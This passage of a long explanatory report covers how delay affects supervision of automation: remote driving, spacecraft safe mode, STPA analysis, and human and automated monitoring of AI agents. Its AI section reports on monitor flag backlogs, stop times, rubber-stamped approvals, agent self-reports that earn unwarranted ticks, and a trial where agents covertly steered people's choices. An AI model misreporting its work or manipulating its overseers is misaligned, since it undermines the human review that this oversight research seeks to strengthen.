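| 150 | 75 | About 295 | 9 of 30 |
| 225 | 100 | About 395 | 3 of 30 |

The program failed because it corrected the car's position using an old picture, overshot and then overcorrected. Khalil and Kwon put the collapse in performance between 150 and 225 milliseconds of video delay. That range fits the measured delay better than the added delay, because completed runs fell most, from 28 to 15, as the measured delay rose from 136 to 211 milliseconds.

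Two of the combinations had nearly the same total delay and produced similar results, although one had most of the delay in the video and the other had more of it in the commands. The program's steering seems to have depended mainly on the total delay, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a difference between the effects of video delay and command delay.

A person might do better or worse than this program, which didn't try to predict where the car would be and at times strayed by more than two metres even without added delay. The senator's office cites earlier research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving by humans dangerous. All of this evidence concerns control of the vehicle and doesn't show how delay affects a remote person's ability to notice that the automation has failed.

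### Why a variable delay can be harder to handle

A varying delay distorts a car's apparent speed, much as it distorts the pit's apparent filling rate. If the delay of the video rises from 150 to 350 milliseconds over one second, the screen shows only 0.8 seconds of driving in that second. A car travelling at 50 km/h then appears to slow to 40. If the delay falls back over the next second, the car appears to speed up to 60. In general:

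speed on screen = true speed × (1 − rise in delay / time over which it rises)

A remote driver who accelerates because the car appears to slow down is correcting a change that never happened. The driver also has to keep adjusting how far to think ahead, because the car is 2.1 metres ahead of where the picture shows it at one moment and 4.9 metres ahead at another.

Software can keep the video delay steady by holding every frame until it is 350 milliseconds old, but the driver then always has the longest delay. Cauchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which small, steady delays disrupted remote control less than highly variable ones. Because the delays in this comparison differed in both size and variability, it doesn't show whether holding the frames would be worthwhile. Khalil and Kwon deliberately kept each delay steady, and a varying delay might have caused trouble at a lower average.

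### Germany's limit on remote driving

Germany has written a limit into law. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), a transport ministry ordinance, has allowed remote driving on approved public roads since December 1, 2025. It caps the speed at 80 km/h and sets this limit for normal operation:

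video delay + command delay ≤ 0.2 seconds

The command delay ends when the order reaches the steering or brakes, so it doesn't include the time they take to respond. The limit is still tight. The remotely driven car in Luxembourg had an average video delay of 193 milliseconds on 5G, which would have left 7 milliseconds for the command.

A longer delay doesn't immediately end the trip. The workstation has to alert the remote driver and show a lower speed, to which the driver must then slow down safely:

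permitted speed = current speed × 0.2 / delay in seconds

If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds at 50 km/h, the permitted speed is 40 km/h. The car then travels 2.8 metres during the delay, the same distance as at 50 km/h with a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the delay is still 0.25 seconds once the car has slowed to 40 km/h, the calculation repeats from that speed and gives 32 km/h, then about 26 km/h. A lasting delay therefore slows the car towards walking pace.

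The ordinance also requires the vehicle to recognise on its own when it has lost a necessary data link or when a system needed for driving has failed. It must then stop in as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights. It must do the same if the remote driver leaves the workstation or ignores warnings to pay attention. Remote driving may resume only after someone has found and removed the cause.

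The ordinance expires on November 30, 2030. Until then, vehicle operators must commission independent research into road safety, the effects on remote drivers and whether the rules are suitable. The 0.2-second limit is therefore partly a trial, and better evidence could justify raising or lowering it.

### Company practice in the United States

The United States has no federal limit on the delay in remote assistance, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's office. In 2026 the office announced a bill that would set standards for delay and for the location and qualifications of remote staff.

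In their letters to Markey, the companies say they rely on the vehicle to stay safe without an answer from remote staff. Aurora (2026) says its driverless trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a remote specialist didn't respond. Motional and Nuro say their vehicles bring themselves to a safe state if they lose the connection.

A stopped vehicle can still be in danger or in the way, so some companies allow limited remote control at very low speed. Tesla lets remote staff take over only as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and limits them to 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car travels about 2.2 metres in half a second. Specially trained Waymo staff can use a tool to move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

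Automatic stops can also overload the people who are supposed to resolve them. In February 2026, Waymo had more than 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. This can work because the vehicles rarely all need help at once, and Waymo says the vehicles resolve most of their requests before an assistant answers. But if a widespread problem made all 3,000 ask for help at once, and each case took 30 seconds, the last vehicle would wait more than 21 minutes.

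### When a vehicle follows bad advice

The safety of remote assistance depends on the vehicle's ability to reject a wrong or outdated answer. All seven companies say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Motional's vehicles check their surroundings again at the moment of the manoeuvre, and May Mobility's system rejects commands that have expired.

The senator's office cites as a counterexample an NTSB finding that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The office asks whether late video contributed but presents no evidence that it did. The case does show that the vehicle's own check can fail to catch a serious mistake.

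This weakness is hard to remove, because vehicles request help in situations they can't resolve themselves. Shi and colleagues describe an assistant telling a vehicle that it can drive through an area where it has detected an object. The vehicle may then ignore the object, so its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. They conclude that the assistant must watch continuously whenever advice takes a vehicle beyond the conditions it was designed for. A delay of a few seconds, which was harmless while the vehicle stood still, then matters again.

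### Spacecraft safe mode

A distant spacecraft has to protect itself in an emergency because its signals may take hours to reach its supervisors. When its computer detects a serious fault, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It stops its planned activities, switches off nonessential equipment, keeps itself powered and at a safe temperature, and tries to contact Earth. It then waits for instructions while people on Earth do most of the diagnosis.

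On July 4, 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe flew past Pluto, its main computer became overloaded while compressing data and storing the flyby commands at the same time. Without waiting for instructions, the probe switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and radioed Earth.

Controllers lost the probe's signal at 1:54 p.m. US Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 p.m. Radio signals took about four and a half hours to reach Earth, so the probe had resumed transmitting about three hours before anyone on Earth could see that it had stopped. The controllers then diagnosed the overload, waiting about nine hours for the result of each command, and the probe resumed its scientific work on July 7.

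If the probe had stopped to wait for help during the flyby, it would have missed observations that it couldn't turn back to make. For those days, the engineers programmed it to recover from a fault and rejoin its schedule without waiting for Earth. Whether a machine can safely stop depends on what it is doing, just as a car can stop safely in a car park but not always on a motorway.

### Finding dangerous delays with STPA

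System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards before they cause an accident. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it to also cover accidents in which every component works as designed. It treats safety as a control problem, in which a person or computer gives orders based on a belief about the system, and feedback keeps that belief up to date. If the feedback is late, a competent person can give a dangerous order even when the equipment works perfectly.

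The analysis has four steps. As an example, take a driverless car that asks a remote assistant to approve a left turn across oncoming traffic.

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is a collision, and the hazard is that the car turns when the way isn't clear.
2. Draw the control structure. The assistant sends approvals to the car's driving system, which operates the car, and video travels back to the assistant.
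3. List the ways in which an order could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe order.

For the third step, STPA uses four standard categories.

| Category | Approval of the left turn |
|---|---|
| The order is missing when needed | The car stays in the junction and blocks a fire engine |
| The order is given when it is unsafe | The assistant approves a turn into the path of an oncoming car |
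| The order comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence | The gap in traffic closes before the approval arrives |
| The order ends too soon or lasts too long | The approval remains valid, and the car uses it after the gap has closed |

Delayed feedback is one reason an approval may come too late. Motional reports that the video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the assistant and the approval takes 0.08 seconds to return. If the assistant needs four seconds to decide, the approval reaches the car about 4.4 seconds after the camera took the picture. An oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 61 metres in that time, so if it was 60 metres from the junction in the picture, it has reached the junction by the time the approval arrives.

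The analyst turns this scenario into design requirements. The approval could carry the time of the picture it was based on and expire after, say, two seconds. The car should also check the gap with its own sensors just before it turns. The analyst then asks the same questions about these safeguards. For example, a clock error could make an old approval look new, but the designer can avoid this by using the car's own clock both to stamp the picture and to check its age.

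STPA depends on analysts thinking to ask about delay, and it doesn't show how likely a scenario is or whether a two-second limit is practical. If assistants usually need four seconds, nearly every approval would expire, and the designer would have to give them a different task.

### When the protection fails

A machine's automatic protection can also fail. In November 2006 NASA's Mars Global Surveyor responded to a problem with a solar panel by turning to an angle that exposed a battery to direct sunlight. Its programmed safety response didn't check whether the new position would keep it cool enough. The battery overheated, and both batteries ran down. The antenna was pointing the wrong way, so the orbiter couldn't send data about its condition, and NASA lost it.

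Protection that works well can also leave people further out of the loop. They get less practice, and the machine may hide a problem by compensating for it, as the autopilot did with the trim failure and the ice.

One solution is to make the protection simple and separate from the main system. Stopping a car is easier than driving it through traffic, and a separate system may still work when the main one has failed. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr therefore requires an emergency braking system that is functionally distinct from the system for automatic stops. Separation helps less if both systems rely on the same camera, or if their designers overlooked the same danger, as the designers of the orbiter did.

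Another option is to keep people informed after the machine has acted. Shi and colleagues explain that German rules for self-driving vehicles require a "technical supervisor" to investigate what triggered an automatic stop, and whether it was necessary, before the vehicle continues. This gives the supervisor some practice in diagnosis and can reveal protection that triggers too often, but it doesn't reveal failures that the protection didn't respond to.

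Automatic protection against failures that are too fast for anyone to correct takes no useful role away from the supervisor. People could still make a difference in slower failures, but only if they are watching. Waymo's remote assistants don't monitor vehicles continuously and respond only when a vehicle sends a request for help. The German technical supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously either. If a vehicle misjudges a situation without detecting any uncertainty, it won't send a request, and remote assistants may not see the mistake until somebody reports it.

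Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the real question is whether the vehicle and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Outsiders cannot yet judge this well, partly because all seven companies asked by a senator's office refused to say how often their remote staff intervene.

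## Supervising AI agents that act faster than people review

A remote assistant usually deals with a driverless car's request in seconds, but people who supervise AI agents may let them work for an hour before looking at anything they have done. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, code editor or database. It can often take several actions in the time a person needs to read about one.

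A record of each action can reach the supervisor's screen almost at once, so the information delay is short. Most of the exposure time passes after the record arrives and before someone reads it.

### How an agent's work reaches a person

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. It shows the agent's work in four ways:

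- A live view shows the browser while the agent uses it, and a log lists each action. The supervisor can catch a mistake as it happens, but only by watching.
- Summaries condense groups of actions. They are quicker to read, but they can leave out the action that went wrong.
- An approval request holds the agent back before an action that it can't undo. The agent waits until the person answers.
- The finished result appears with a final summary. By then the agent has made all its mistakes.

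Eight of the 12 people in their first study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, and review its work later. If the agent needs an answer during that time, it has to wait. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the AI company Anthropic, sessions with its model Claude are idle about 80 percent of the time, waiting for human input. An agent that doesn't need an answer keeps working and can repeat a mistake until someone reviews the work.

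### Counting the actions before a review

In a hypothetical example, an agent updates the prices in a large online shop, one product every four seconds. At 14:00 it opens last year's price list by mistake, and every price it enters from then on is wrong. No alarm sounds. Each change appears in the log after one second, but the supervisor is in a meeting until 14:40.

| Part of the exposure time | Duration | Wrong prices entered |
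|---|---|---|
| Entry reaches the log | 1 second | 0 |
| Wait for the supervisor to look | 39 minutes 59 seconds | 600 |
| Noticing time | 5 minutes | 75 |
| Decision to stop the agent | 2 minutes | 30 |
| Stop takes effect | 20 seconds | 5 |
| Total | 47 minutes 20 seconds | 710 |

The total follows from the agent's speed:

wrong actions = actions per minute × exposure time in minutes

A faster log could save at most one second, which would prevent less than one wrong price. Halving the wait for the supervisor would prevent 300. A new version of the agent that worked ten times as fast would enter 7,100 wrong prices in the same time, even if the supervisor responded just as quickly. If the supervisor waited for the finished result at 18:00, the agent working at its original speed would enter 3,600 wrong prices before the review began.

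Stopping the agent doesn't correct the prices already in the shop. Customers may also have placed orders at those prices, which the shop can't simply reverse.

### Developers rarely watch in real time

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 software developers how they supervised coding agents. Sixteen of them used agents several times a week. The researchers found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result.

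The developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Intervening halfway was also unreliable, and watching is less worthwhile when the only useful response is to start over. One developer found that an agent didn't get back on track after a correction, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

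Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers could do without monitoring because they split their work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. But the interviews took place in July and August 2025, and some people have since given agents much larger tasks. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request, while people supervised and approved the results. In a longer task, an early mistake can spoil more work before a review at the end.

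Reviewing also took a lot of effort, because the developers had to understand code they hadn't written and check it again each time the agent revised it. To save effort, some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or accepted code because it passed its tests. Others skimmed the output, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month before.

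These interviews describe working habits and don't show how many failures the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, so practice elsewhere may differ.

### Missed defects and high confidence

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured detection directly. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

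Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome and missed it or failed to fix it in the other 43. In 34 of those, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded.

Most of these participants had tried to check the code. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example couldn't reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund could, because the total should have been zero. The table shows how far participants got.

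| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Silent defect in the code | 71 |
| At least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| A check aimed at the task's requirements | 40 |
| A result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects in other ways. The most common way to miss a defect was to check only things that were irrelevant to it. In five tasks, participants had a result on the screen that exposed the defect but missed it because they didn't understand the result.

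A supervisor's activity can be a poor sign of attention. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they resolved the defect, 62 percent compared with 43, perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

People with more programming experience did better. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57 percent, although the groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

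A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a failed check, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the contrast is suggestive at best, but it fits the earlier findings on complacency.

In the first half of the experiment, participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects. In the second half, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, they resolved 18 of 35. They made extra checks about equally often in both halves, but the later checks were better targeted. Practice and feedback could each explain some of this improvement.

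The defects were artificial, and detection rates ranged from 8 percent in the hardest task to 75 percent in the easiest. The overall rate is therefore a poor predictor of detection in other kinds of work. But participants could see the agent's code as soon as it was ready, so they could not have caught more defects by getting it sooner.

### An interface that saved time

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies to test whether a better display could help. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used work done by an agent in Magentic-UI.

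In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. The live view showed this assumption, but only two participants noticed it, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

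Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps.
- A text summary linked its statements to screenshots.
- A checklist showed which of the task's requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this in 39 percent of cases with the flowchart, 52 percent with the summary and 65 percent with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Several participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this because the sequence of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried out one of them badly.

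In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared this new interface with the original. Each participant used each interface to judge four answers, two of which were wrong. The counts in the table are derived from the published percentages and averages.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
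| Mean time to catch a wrong answer (seconds) | 271 | 230 |
| Mean confidence when missing a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught errors about 15 percent faster with the new interface but didn't catch more of them. Their two extra correct judgements came from no longer rejecting correct answers. With so few participants, the gain in speed is also uncertain, and the range of plausible effects includes no gain.

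The rise in confidence is more worrying, although it is based on equally few participants. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks marking requirements as complete contributed to it. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick.

Faster information shortens a response only if the supervisor recognises the failure. In the online shop, cutting the five minutes it takes the supervisor to notice the mistake by 15 percent would prevent about 11 of the 710 wrong prices. If the supervisor overlooked the mistake and came back 40 minutes later, the agent would enter another 600.

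### Time-to-review-and-patch

AI companies run too many agents for people to read everything they do. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time. Companies therefore use other AI systems to monitor the agents and flag suspicious activity for people to review.

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed that companies report how long this process takes. Their measure, time-to-review-and-patch, is the sum of three periods:

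1. From the agent's action to the monitor's flag.
2. From the flag to the start of a person's review.
3. From the review to adequate mitigation of the problem.

In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff ended the run 2.5 hours after that. The whole process took up to 168 minutes, nearly nine tenths of it after the review began. Flagging the behaviour instantly would have saved at most 15 minutes.

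The last period ends when the failure has been mitigated, which can take longer than stopping the agent. In the online shop, it would end only when the correct prices had been restored.

A surge of flags lengthens the second period, just as a burst of alarms delayed the printer at Three Mile Island. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week. Automated filtering and summaries reduce these to about 50 that people review. If a single incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, and people kept to that pace, the backlog would last:

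5,000 flags / 50 reviews a week = 100 weeks

Reviewers would surely work faster in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, but they would have to work at 100 times their usual rate to finish within a week. However, thousands of flags may have one cause, and a reviewer who recognises it could deal with them all by stopping one job. The number of flags is therefore a better sign of pressure on reviewers than of how long the danger will last.

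Pistillo and colleagues want governments to treat an increase in the time taken to settle flags as a warning that human review is overloaded. But a company could shorten this time by letting AI systems settle flags without a person, so Pistillo and colleagues recommend reporting those cases separately. The measure also leaves out every failure that the monitor doesn't flag, so a company whose monitor missed most problems could still report a short time for the few it caught.

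### Deciding to stop and stopping

Review delay is the time people take to look at a problem and decide what to do. Stopping delay is the time from their order until the agent stops. It corresponds to the command delay plus the time the order needs to take effect.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, covers the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system that can stop jobs across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop all model output if it goes down itself.

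The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, so they exclude any time before it. In the incident that OpenAI disclosed, if the person had ordered a stop as soon as they began the review, the run would have ended about 19 minutes after the agent's action instead of up to 168. The published times don't show how the 2.5 hours were divided between deciding and stopping. If most of that time was spent deciding, a faster stop would have made little difference.

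A fixed deadline can limit how long people take to decide. Pistillo and colleagues report that staff who receive an alert are expected either to establish quickly that it is false or to pause the activity within 30 minutes. If people keep to this, a surge of alerts interrupts a lot of harmless work instead of giving agents more time to do damage. The run in the disclosed incident continued for five times that limit, though it may have happened before the rule existed.

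Even a short delay in stopping agents matters when many run at once. OpenAI used about 10,000 coordinated agents to solve one mathematics problem. If 10,000 agents each act every four seconds, they take 87,500 actions during a 35-second delay.

### Approval before the action

The surest way to keep a wrong action from running for an hour is to hold actions until a person approves them. If the reviewer catches the mistake, the exposure time is zero, but every held action is delayed by the review.

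Suppose the agent in the online shop takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds to prepare a batch of 100 price changes, then waits for approval before entering them. If the supervisor looks in every 40 minutes and approves the batch immediately, the agent is idle 83 percent of the time. Batches of 600 would eliminate the wait, but the supervisor would have 600 prices to check at every visit and might check only a few.

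Approval can also become routine. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The supervisor sees a harmful request about once every five working days, and someone who approves every request is right 99.9 percent of the time. Spending a minute on each request would take more than three hours a day.

There is some evidence that people approve an agent's commands without reading them. People described doing this in interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment. One interviewee said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the replies were mostly "yes" or "no". The researchers conclude from the experiment that leaving the final approval to the user isn't enough for meaningful responsibility, because the user may not understand the work well enough to judge it.

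The person's judgement may not be independent of the agent either. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers covertly assigned each participant's AI agent an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86 percent of the time. The figure alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen it anyway. The trial studied decisions rather than the detection of failures, but an agent can similarly influence someone who relies on its description of its own request.

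Approving a plan in advance lets the supervisor correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts, but many mistakes arise later. For example, a supervisor who approves a plan to look up aquarium prices can't know that the agent will fail to find a price and guess.

Reviewing actions afterwards lets the agent work without interruption and lets the reviewer judge actual results instead of proposals. It works only if someone checks in time and the changes can be undone. Requiring approval beforehand therefore makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments or messages to customers. If those made up one request in 20, a supervisor who receives 200 requests a day would have ten to read and could spend several minutes on each. Someone still has to decide in advance which actions need approval, and if they leave out one that can't be undone, it loses this protection without anyone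 noticing.

The design of an approval request can make people less likely to approve it automatically. Four participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to propose an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting the agent's suggestion. For the price changes, the request could show the old price, the new price and the date of the price list. Seeing last year's date would give a supervisor a specific reason to reject the changes, which a list of 100 plausible prices would not.

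For actions that the supervisor can undo, a limit on unreviewed work is a compromise. The shop could let the agent enter prices freely but make it pause after 300 unchecked prices. If the supervisor checked its work every 40 minutes, the agent would work for 20 minutes and wait for 20. A mistake could affect at most 300 prices before the next review, however fast the agent became.

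## Testing whether a monitoring arrangement works

A limit of 300 unchecked prices protects the online shop only if the supervisor notices the wrong ones. Whoever has to approve such an arrangement can test this by causing some failures and recording what the supervisor does. This is more direct than using published experiments to estimate the chance of detection, because those experiments involved other people and other displays.

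### Inserting failures

1. Choose failures that could really happen, including silent ones and slow ones.
2. Work out the time to harm for each, which is the deadline for passing the test.
3. Pick the times at random from ordinary shifts, including nights and busy periods. Tell supervisors that there will be tests, but not when.
4. Insert each failure where a real one would start, so that news of it passes through the usual delays and updates.
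5. Record the supervisor's response, and also any alarms the supervisor raises when nothing is wrong.
6. Tell a supervisor who responds that it was a test. Tell those who missed it only after the last test, because the news would make them expect more.

At the pit, the tester can simulate a failure without breaking a coupling by having a computer at the site replace the real readings with those of a stopped pump before they enter the two-minute link. If the tester made the change on the supervisor's computer, the failure would appear two minutes too early. The site's computer also has to intercept the order for the standby pump and simulate its effect. A second person watches the true readings during the test in case a real failure begins.

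Night shifts matter in testing because people may do worse on them. *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators* (Pigeau, 1995) reports that radar operators watching for aircraft entering Canadian airspace were particularly likely to take longer to detect them as a midnight shift went on.

If testing at the real site is too dangerous, a simulation can replace it. *Determining Simulation Fidelity Necessary for Evaluating Onboard Vehicle Capabilities and Crew Roles* (Wu, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing a new tool with its intended users, in a setting that preserves how the real system works. A laptop that shows readings two minutes late could therefore be a better test of monitoring the pit than a perfect copy of the control room with live readings.

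### Six times to record

The table shows two tests at the pit. On the morning of the first test, a backlog on the link has increased the delay from the usual two minutes to eight.

| Event | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Failure starts | 10:00 | 14:00 |
| Failure first appears on the display | 10:08 | 14:02 |
| Supervisor first looks | 10:09 | 14:08 |
| Supervisor recognises the failure | 10:10 | 14:10 |
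| Supervisor gives the order | 10:11 | 14:11 |
| Standby pump reaches full flow | 10:15 | 14:15 |

The exposure time is 15 minutes in both tests, but the causes differ. In the first, the evidence took eight minutes to cross the link, and the supervisor took two more to look and recognise the failure. In the second, the evidence was on the display after two minutes, but the supervisor took another eight to look and recognise the failure. Clearing the backlog would have helped in the first test, and an alarm would have helped in the second.

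The first look is the hardest of these times to record. A log of when the supervisor opened the page is a rough substitute for an eye tracker, but the supervisor may have opened the page without reading it. The first look is worth recording because people can miss something either because they never looked at it or because they looked and didn't recognise it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for letters. Under ordinary conditions the students missed 32 percent of the targets, and in slightly more than half of those misses they had never looked at the target. At the pit, an alarm could draw attention to a reading that nobody has looked at, while a supervisor who looks at the reading and sees nothing wrong may need training or a clearer display.

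To separate recognition from the decision, the tester can ask supervisors to press a button as soon as they suspect a problem.

### Counting misses

Average detection time can make a worse supervisor look better if it includes only detected failures. Suppose one supervisor notices eight failures after a minute each and two more after 11 minutes each, for an average of three minutes. A second supervisor who notices the same eight after a minute each but never notices the other two has an average of one minute.

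The tester should therefore report, alongside the average, the share of failures missed and the share corrected within the time to harm. If the time to harm left only five minutes to notice a failure, both supervisors would have failed the same two tests.

False alarms need a separate count too, because a supervisor who reports a failure every few minutes will miss very few.

### Rare failures are easier to miss

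A tester who inserts a failure every ten minutes can collect results quickly, but they will probably overstate how well people detect failures in normal operation, when failures are rarer. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which observers missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

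Detection can get much worse when items appear less than 1 percent of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Mitroff and Biggs's analysis of results from a phone game about airport security. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

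*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were more inclined to answer that no target was present, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Most people who supervise automation get no such feedback, so the experiments that provided it may overstate the effect in the workplace. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that some weaker results were never published.

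Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention instead. Both explanations could apply to a supervisor who hasn't seen a failure in months. But participants in these experiments had to search every picture and give an answer, whereas a supervisor can also miss a failure by not checking the display. The experiments are good evidence that rarity harms detection, but not of how much it would harm detection at the pit.

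Inserted failures also change the behaviour the tester wants to measure. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10 percent of the displays. The students found 68.7 percent of the targets. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a target, the students found 74.4 percent of the targets in the ordinary displays. Most of the gain was for the letter that appeared in 80 percent of the extra displays. In a further experiment, students did not get better at finding a letter that never appeared in the extra displays.

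Becker and colleagues conclude that people look harder for whatever they have come to expect. If every test involves stopping the pump, supervisors may get better at noticing a stopped pump but not a blocked intake. Supervisors may also lose the benefit once the tests end, so the results apply only to a site that keeps testing.

To limit these effects, the tester can spread a few failures over many supervisors and separately analyse the first one each supervisor faces. That first failure is the closest to real conditions, which is also why *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* gave each participant only one.

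### Test images in airport security

Many airports test baggage screeners during everyday work with a system called threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the pictures of passengers' bags. If the screener reports the item, the system reveals that it was a test, and the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Test images appeared on 2.9 percent of bags. The paper compares the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

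Screeners who did well on the test images also tended to do well in the covert tests, so the images helped identify weaker screeners. About 100 images per person allowed a rough comparison, as long as the images were difficult enough. But the screeners found 79 percent of the real items and a larger share of the test images. Someone who finds 90 percent of test images will therefore probably find fewer than 90 percent of real threats.

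One reason may be that some test images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 34 percent looked artificial or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 percent for images added to loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those added to bags. A tester at the pit could make a similar mistake by inserting a flow reading of exactly zero when the real meter's reading always fluctuates a little.

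Results can also differ greatly from place to place, so a site can't rely on another site's results, even for the same kind of work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) mentions an undercover operation in which airport screeners missed more than 70 percent of mock weapons and explosives.

### How many tests are enough

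If a supervisor misses a share p of failures, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that would give such a perfect result only 5 percent of the time:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 tests this gives 9.5 percent. The table also shows the limit when the supervisor misses one failure.

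| Tests | Limit with no misses | Limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If supervisors miss none of the test failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on their miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Showing that they miss fewer than one failure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without a miss, and few sites could run that many.

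Whether a 9.5 percent miss rate is good enough depends on how often the automation fails and how much damage a missed failure does. If the pump fails once a year, that rate means one missed failure every ten or eleven years on average.

These limits assume that the tests are independent, but ten tests of one person are not, because a careless supervisor is likely to miss several. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, followed screeners through four months of ordinary shifts. In their statistical model, differences between people and between sessions accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in whether a screener found a test image. If results at the pit cluster as much, a rough correction is:

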